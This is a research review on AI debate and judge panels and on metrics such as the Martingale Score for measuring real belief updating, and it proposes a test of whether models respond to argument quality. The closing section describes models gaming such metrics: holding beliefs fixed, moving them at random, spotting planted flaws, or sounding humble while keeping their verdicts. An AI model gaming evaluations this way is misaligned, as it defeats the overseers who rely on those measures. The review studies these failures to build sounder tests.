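Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges do better than one, using both voting and discussion. For the human votes, they took the existing verdicts of 216 people who had judged debates alone and sorted them by debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent, and the second was the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

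Weighting votes by confidence made only two more groups correct before the debate and two more after it, so group accuracy rose 19.4 points with or without the weighting. The accuracy of the individuals in these groups rose 13 points. A majority vote enlarges such a shift when the judges' average accuracy rises from slightly below 50 percent to above it.

Discussion did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In another experiment, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after. Six people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In a further experiment, each of 105 people discussed the debate with two models, which argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, a difference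 that could easily be due to chance.

The model panels resembled human juries, in which strong first-ballot majorities usually win. Each panel had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, two with one general belief in their instructions and one with the opposite belief. During discussion, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree on a verdict, the minority gave way 53.8 percent of the time, and the share of panels with the right answer fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Accuracy fell mainly in panels where most judges had the true belief, from 92.6 to 81.9 percent. Some of that drop reflects the scoring, because the researchers counted a panel that failed to agree as wrong.

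Minority judges who started out right switched more often than those who started out wrong. In these uniform panels of three, 25.8 percent of minority judges with the true belief abandoned the right answer, while 17.7 percent of those with the false belief adopted it. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 percent. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive in such panels, which would challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the gap was not statistically significant. They also raise the possibility that the judges with the false belief held it more firmly, even though both groups received the same kind of instruction.

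Panels that mixed five different models showed the reverse. With seven judges, minorities that were right gave way 11.1 percent of the time and minorities that were wrong 27.8 percent, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The result can't be attributed to the variety of models alone, because the researchers also gave these judges different demographic profiles. The false belief also took hold less often in the mixed panels, so more of their judges were right before the debate. Right answers may have spread more easily there because they had more supporters than the assigned beliefs suggest.

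### Persuasive style and speaking order

A debate can also sway judges through features that have little to do with which side is right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, planted such features in debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The 369 judges each read one debate, but not the story, and received a bonus if they chose the right side.

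The researchers rewrote one side's arguments in one of four styles. They applied each style to the debater accusing the culprit in some debates and to the debater accusing the innocent suspect in others. The first, anchoring, repeatedly judged everything else against a fact from the opening. The second used logical fallacies, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim. The third stated ordinary facts in technical or legal jargon, and the fourth made the argument longer. Including the original versions, there were 68 debates.

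On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points toward the rewritten side (p = .002). Judges chose that side in 59 percent of the altered debates. The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant. The average probably overstates the effect these styles would have in an arbitrary debate, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten version only if it had changed at least one of six model judges' verdicts in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so a judge who was swayed by them isn't necessarily biased.

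Few judges could tell how a debate had been altered. After giving their verdict, 55 percent of those who had read an altered debate reported some bias, but so did 49 percent of those who had read an original. The 30 percent who correctly named the rewritten side had chosen it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. Noticing the bias may have protected them, or people who had just rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased when asked.

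Speaking order was associated with a larger difference. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 percent when the accuser spoke second. In the original debates, those figures were 75 and 32 percent. Judges chose the rewritten side 67 percent of the time when it spoke first and 50 percent when it spoke second.

Liu and colleagues treat this as an advantage for the first speaker, but they never reversed the order within a story. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so comparing the two orders also means comparing different stories. The stories varied in difficulty. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72 percent on the easiest story to 29 percent on the hardest.

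The six model judges' verdicts are weak evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. On the original debates, they gave 5 right verdicts out of 12 for the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first and 8 out of 12 for the other two, so the second pair was not harder for them. But people may find different stories hard, and four stories are too few to settle the matter, so the researchers would need to run each debate in both orders.

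In the detective study, Liu and colleagues asked judges for a decision only after the debate, so the results show what can sway a verdict but not whether anyone changed their mind. Confident judges were also less reliable than in the science debates. People who were at least 85 percent confident after the science debates were right 75 percent of the time, while judges in the detective study who chose one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

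The judges' explanations suggest that attention to concrete evidence may help. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for everyone else who gave an explanation. Most of the difference comes from one story, in which a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom. The culprit wore pointed heels that left marks in the carpet, while the innocent suspect wore a baggy suit with large pockets. In this story, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who cited something else. But the judges wrote their explanations after choosing a side, so one who had picked the culprit on a hunch could still have cited the heel marks.

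## How to measure real updating

Comparing a judge's or model's first and last answers shows whether they changed, but not why. The Martingale Score adds to this comparison by measuring whether the first belief predicts which way the belief will move.

### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues take a set of questions and record two beliefs for each, $b_i$ before a step of reasoning and a later one after it. Each belief is a probability between 0 and 1, and $\Delta b_i$ is the change. They then fit a straight line, $\Delta b_i = \beta_0 + M b_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\beta_0$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The slope is the score:

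$$M = \frac{\sum_i (\Delta b_i - \overline{\Delta b})(b_i - \bar b)}{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}.$$

Rational beliefs are martingales, so the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If the slope $M$ is 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.8 gains on average 0.06 more than a claim that starts at 0.2. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall relative to low ones.

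The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, opinions from r/ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments), and whether an AI conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself. In both cases, the researchers gave it no special instruction, told it to doubt its own opinion, or told it to argue only for that opinion. This makes 54 settings each for chain of thought and debate.

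The score was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought settings. The results for debate were mixed. Averaging the published scores for each kind of question gives:

| Questions | Chain of thought: average | Positive scores | Debate: average | Positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | 18 of 18 | −0.010 | 6 of 18 |
| Opinions | 0.102 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 17 of 18 |
| Paper reviews | 0.057 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 18 of 18 |

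He and colleagues conclude from a regression across all settings that debate reduces entrenchment. The averages support this for forecasts, where no debate score differed significantly from zero, but suggest the opposite for paper reviews. The two methods are also hard to compare because the scores measure entrenchment per step, and a turn in a debate is not equivalent to a step in a chain of thought.

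A good measure of entrenchment should rise when a model is told to argue only for its existing opinion. The score did rise on forecasts, where the chain-of-thought average was 0.062 with that instruction, 0.031 with no instruction and 0.018 with the instruction to be self-critical. On paper reviews, however, three of the six models had negative scores when told to argue only for their existing opinion, and these were the only negative scores for chain of thought. The score therefore seems to work better for forecasts than for reviews.

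Among the forecasting settings, scores further from zero went with worse forecasts. A score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than the 0.25 of pure guessing, and a score of 0.04 to one slightly worse. He et al. call this relationship causal, which is too strong, because whatever makes a model reason badly in some setting could both entrench its beliefs and make its forecasts worse. They acknowledge that they did not establish the link for paper reviews, and suggest this is because conference decisions are too noisy to serve as ground truth.

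### What the score can miss

A score of zero is weak evidence of rational updating. An ideal reasoner scores zero, but so does a model that never changes its beliefs. A model that becomes 5 points more confident in every claim it considers also scores zero, because the constant $\beta_0$ absorbs a uniform shift.

Noise in the readings is another problem. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, showed that it pushes the slope down. If a first reading happens to be too high, the next one will usually be lower, and the model will seem to have backed away from its opinion. For a perfectly rational reasoner whose true beliefs have variance $V$, and readings with independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected slope is not zero but

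$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{V + \sigma^2}.$$

If the standard deviation is 0.2 for true beliefs and 0.1 for the errors, the slope is $-0.01/0.05 = -0.2$, which is further from zero than any chain-of-thought score He and colleagues reported. Such noise can't explain the 51 positive scores they reported, and it may have made those scores too small. It could explain some of the negative scores for debates about forecasts.

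Akke and colleagues correct the bias with a third reading from one step earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the other two. They tested this on a simulated reasoner that follows Bayes' rule exactly. With noisy readings, the usual method gave a slope of −0.035 and the corrected method gave 0.002.

The beliefs in the Martingale Score also come from an outside judge, usually GPT-4o. He and colleagues tell the judge to read the model's reasoning and give its own probability "as an independent third-party observer" after each step. The score therefore measures how the reasoning would change a reader's belief, which may differ from the model's own confidence. Two people rated small samples, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. This shows that different readers interpret the text similarly, but it doesn't show what the model would answer if stopped at each step.

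The judge also receives all the steps at once. It is told to rate each step using only that step and the earlier ones, but if the conclusion influences its first rating even slightly, the score will be too high. If a rational model's belief changes by $\Delta$ and the judge's first rating already includes a fraction $\lambda$ of that change, first ratings will be too high where the belief later rises and too low where it later falls. The covariance between first rating and measured change becomes $\lambda(1-\lambda)\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$, which is positive, so the model looks entrenched. Nobody has shown that this happened, but showing the judge one step at a time would rule it out.

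Entrenchment may also be limited to reasoning without new evidence. Akke and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose batches of chemistry and biology experiments, see the results and choose again, for ten rounds. Even after the correction for noise, the slopes were negative at every step. Beliefs also moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified, which violates Augenblick and Rabin's rule. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to new data. Some of the excess movement may come from overconfident starting beliefs, which would fit the finding that beliefs moved about three times as much in the first update as in later ones.

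A debate falls between these two situations, because a peer's message is new to the model but may contain no new facts. Researchers therefore have to measure whether models update too little or too much in debates, because they can't assume either.

### A combined test

This section proposes a method that combines measurements of a model's beliefs with controlled changes to what the model reads. The method has not been published, but each part adapts a design that researchers have already used.

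Each model first answers alone, in private, and gives a probability for every option. The experimenter repeats this about ten times in fresh conversations to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. A single answer would be a poor baseline. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o each of 198 science questions three times in identical calls, 22.4 percent of the pairs of answers to the same question disagreed.

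The repeats also remove the bias from noise. Let $b'$ and $b''$ be two separate readings of the first belief, and $b_{\text{after}}$ the belief after the exchange. The corrected slope is

$$M^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(b_{\text{after}} - b'',\; b')}{\mathrm{Cov}(b'',\; b')}.$$

The calculation now uses two separate readings of the first belief, so a chance error in one can't make the belief appear to retreat when it hasn't. Researchers should also repeat the reading a few times within one conversation. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model's successive answers, which means its belief should not shift systematically just because it keeps answering.

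The experimenter then starts several separate runs for each question, called arms. All but the last begin from the same first answer:

| Arm | What the model receives | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection only | a request to reconsider | changes that need no peer |
| Peers' answers only | the same request and the peers' bare answers | conformity, when compared with reflection |
| Full arguments | the peers' answers and reasons | what reasons add to bare answers |
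| Altered arguments | one fixed answer with either a sound or a flawed argument | response to argument quality |
| Mirrored order | the full arguments in reverse order | order effects |
| No first vote | the full arguments before it has given any answer | the effect of committing to an answer |

The reflection, answers-only and full-argument arms follow Hao and colleagues' design. In the last arm, the peers' arguments must come from recordings of other runs, since a standard debate can't start without opening answers. If models end with their usual private answer more often when they have voted first, the vote itself is keeping them from changing their answer. The mirrored arm may show little effect for some models. When Hao and colleagues shuffled the order of peers' answers for GPT-4o, its rate of conformity changed by less than 2 points. But the arm is still worth running because it takes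 few resources and order has mattered much more in judged debates.

In every arm, the experimenter would use forced readouts to record the model's answer before it writes anything and at several points in its reply. Batra and colleagues cut replies off after 0, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of their length. The experimenter should take these readouts whether or not the answer changes, or the test will miss cases in which a model was about to give in but recovered while writing.

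Readouts need the reflection arm as a control too. In Qwen3.5-9B's debates on public policy and moral trade-offs, Batra and colleagues found that answers changed 15 to 20 points more often in the readouts than in the written replies. Much of this gap is probably instability rather than hidden persuasion, because the readouts changed even more often, by up to 19 points, when the model reflected without peers.

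The last part is a related question, like the one Carro and colleagues asked some of their judges. Suppose a model wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds in the gem problem and got 560, then read a peer's solution and switched to 595. The experimenter then asks about a chest with 200 diamonds and the same rules. A model that understood the correction should answer 695, while one that only copied its peer's number will probably repeat its mistake and answer 660. Some runs must include the new question without any debate, because it may be easier than the old one.

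### Why argument quality is the central measure

None of the other arms directly tests whether a better argument has more effect. A model may change its answer more often when it reads full arguments than when it reads bare answers, yet be responding to their length or confident tone. The altered arguments address this. For an answer $Y$ that the model did not give at first, its sensitivity to argument quality is

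$$S = P(\text{adopts } Y \mid \text{sound argument for } Y) - P(\text{adopts } Y \mid \text{flawed argument for } Y).$$

The answer, the peer's description, the length and the tone stay the same. In the gem problem, the sound argument for 595 uses counts of 140 rubies and 280 emeralds. A flawed one could contain two wrong steps, 175 − 35 = 130 and 2 × 130 = 290, whose errors cancel so that the total is still 595.

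If a model ratifies its early verdict, it will adopt $Y$ in both cases about as rarely as when it reflects alone, and $S$ will be near zero. If it conforms, $S$ will also be near zero, but the model will adopt $Y$ often, even when it sees only the answer. A clearly positive $S$ indicates updating, and a correct answer to the related question would strengthen that conclusion. Most models will probably show a mixture. Making the same comparison with changes in probability would also detect a model that becomes less sure without changing its answer.

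Hao and colleagues came close to this test when they varied the support for a fixed wrong answer. They compared empty remarks with a plausible false argument, which tests whether models respond to content but not whether they can tell sound arguments from unsound ones. The results varied in their further checks. For GPT-4o, the 13-point effect of empty reasoning shrank to 2 points in another set of calls with different prompts and materials. In three selected sets of cases, each with its own wording of the empty remarks, adoption of the wrong answer ranged from 20 to 39 percent. The plausible argument led to more adoption than the empty remarks every time. An experimenter should therefore write several versions of each argument and trust only differences that hold across them.

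A strong model can also have a low $S$ even though it reads carefully, because it may notice the errors in the flawed solution to the gem problem, redo the sum and reach 595 anyway. The test works better when an argument contains information that the model can't work out for itself, as in Khan and colleagues' debates about a story that the judge couldn't read. There, sound and flawed arguments would differ in whether the passage they quote supports the answer.

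Tests should also present models with polished arguments for wrong answers, since a debater that accepts every good argument is of little use if it accepts most bad ones too. A strong track record made Batra and colleagues' models more likely to adopt a peer's answer, so it would be worth varying the peer's stated record along with the quality of its argument. If a model follows a reliable peer's flawed argument as readily as its sound one, it is responding to the peer's record rather than the quality of the argument.

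### An invented example

Suppose a team runs the reflection and full-argument arms on the same 1,000 answers and gets these results:

| Change of answer | Debate | Reflection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 130 | 95 | 35 |
| Right to wrong | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| All changes | 300 | 220 | 80 |
| Net gain in right answers | 40 | 35 | 5 |

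Without the reflection arm, the team might report that debate changed 30 percent of answers and raised accuracy by 4.0 points. But reflection alone changed 22 percent and raised accuracy by 3.5 points, so exposure to peers added only 0.5 points. The 80 additional changes were almost as likely to make a right answer wrong as to correct a wrong one.

A sample of 1,000 answers is too small to establish a half-point difference. Suppose 80 answers were right only after debate and 75 only after reflection. The margin of error on the difference would be about 2.4 points either way. Narrowing it to half a point would take about 24,000 answers, and more if several came from copies of a model answering the same question, because those tend to be right or wrong together. Hao and colleagues had a margin of 0.59 points with 4,900 questions, because the majority answer was right in one condition and wrong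 in the other on only 214 of them.

The team then takes 200 answers that started out wrong. In reflection, 20 of them change to the right answer. When a peer gives the right answer without reasons, 60 change. When the peer adds a flawed argument for it, 70 change, and when the argument is sound, 120 change. $S$ is 60 percent minus 35 percent, or 25 points. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is roughly 9 points, which is small enough to distinguish $S$ from zero.

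These invented models respond to good reasons, but debate hardly improved their accuracy. This can happen when their peers seldom have the right answer to argue for, as was often the case in Hao and colleagues' experiment. Net gain measures whether a debate was useful, and $S$ measures whether its participants responded to good reasons. A team that measured only net gain might conclude that its models had ratified their early verdicts, when in fact no model in the group had the right answer.

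### Cost

With one exchange per question, the test needs about 24 responses for each: ten first answers, seven replies (the altered arguments need two) and seven answers to the related question, plus some very short forced readouts. A thousand questions would take about 24,000 responses. Akke and colleagues paid roughly $2,400 for about 100,000 calls to five leading models, and at that rate the test would cost about $600 per model. Hao and colleagues spent around $500 on their main experiments and another $700 on checks, and He and colleagues spent $1,500.

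Debates with several rounds would take more compute. To limit this, it seems better to run the reflection and full-argument arms on every question, and the altered arguments on a random sample, than to test only questions on which the first answers disagree. Models are least stable on those questions, so results from them alone would not describe ordinary debates.

People are much harder to test this way. An experimenter can return a model to its first answer and try another arm, but a person who has read the sound argument can't forget it before reading the flawed one. So each arm needs different people, and several of Carro and colleagues' comparisons were inconclusive even with 507 participants.

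### Questions with no known answer

Of the 2,400 questions in Batra and colleagues' benchmark, 700 have no reference answer, including one on whether legislators should face strict term limits. Net gain can't be calculated for these questions, because corrections can't be counted without a reference answer. The corrected slope, the comparison of movement with uncertainty, and the mirrored order can still be used, because they don't require one.

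So does $S$, provided that the experimenter can judge an argument without knowing which verdict is right. One way is to give the model a fact sheet on term limits and write two arguments for the same side, a sound one that uses the facts correctly and a flawed one that misstates them. The experimenter then does the same for the other side. A model that responds to quality only when the argument favors its own opinion is not updating fairly.

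*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) suggests that models can respond to differences in the strength of evidence when no verdict is certain. Models decided whether to convict after hearing from a prosecution or a defense. Stronger evidence moved them further, and the order of the evidence mattered only somewhat. But all of them departed from Bayes' rule, even when instructed to follow it.

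Opinion questions are a risky way to measure updating because a misleading argument can be very persuasive. Two hundred of the questions in Batra and colleagues' benchmark use arguments from an earlier Anthropic study that measured how far each one moved human readers. Those ratings would be a poor measure of soundness, but they could help researchers match arguments by persuasiveness. If a sound and a flawed argument moved people equally, and a model follows only the sound one, persuasive style is unlikely to be the reason.

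Forecasting questions offer a compromise. Models cannot recall the answers during the debate because the answers are not known yet. Once they are, the experimenter can check whether the models that responded to good arguments also made better predictions.

### Models trained to look open-minded

He et al. suggest turning the Martingale Score into a training objective, as a further test of whether it tracks good reasoning. Training on it alone would be risky, because a model could bring its score to zero by never changing its beliefs or by moving them up and down at random. Comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty would not detect either strategy. For example, if a belief $b$ of 0.5 jumps at random to 0.4 or 0.6, the squared movement is 0.01, and the uncertainty, $b(1-b)$, also falls by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. Measuring $S$ would detect both strategies, because neither model would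 respond differently to sound and flawed arguments.

Polite language is even easier to produce. In Qian's debates, an instruction about tone was enough. A developer whose users like humble assistants could easily end up with a model that thanks its critics and concedes a weakness but keeps its verdict. The proposed test therefore scores only answers and probabilities.

Changing answers too readily may be harder to spot than refusing to change them. A model that changes its answer whenever someone objects can seem open-minded, and its record may even look good on questions it first got wrong. Testing it with flawed arguments, especially against correct answers, would reveal the habit.

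A developer could also train on $S$, and a model might then learn to recognize the kinds of error that experimenters like to plant, such as slips in arithmetic. Evaluators should keep some kinds of flaw out of training and write new ones for each test. The related question also becomes more valuable when developers train on $S$, because the model has to apply the correction to a case its peer never discussed.
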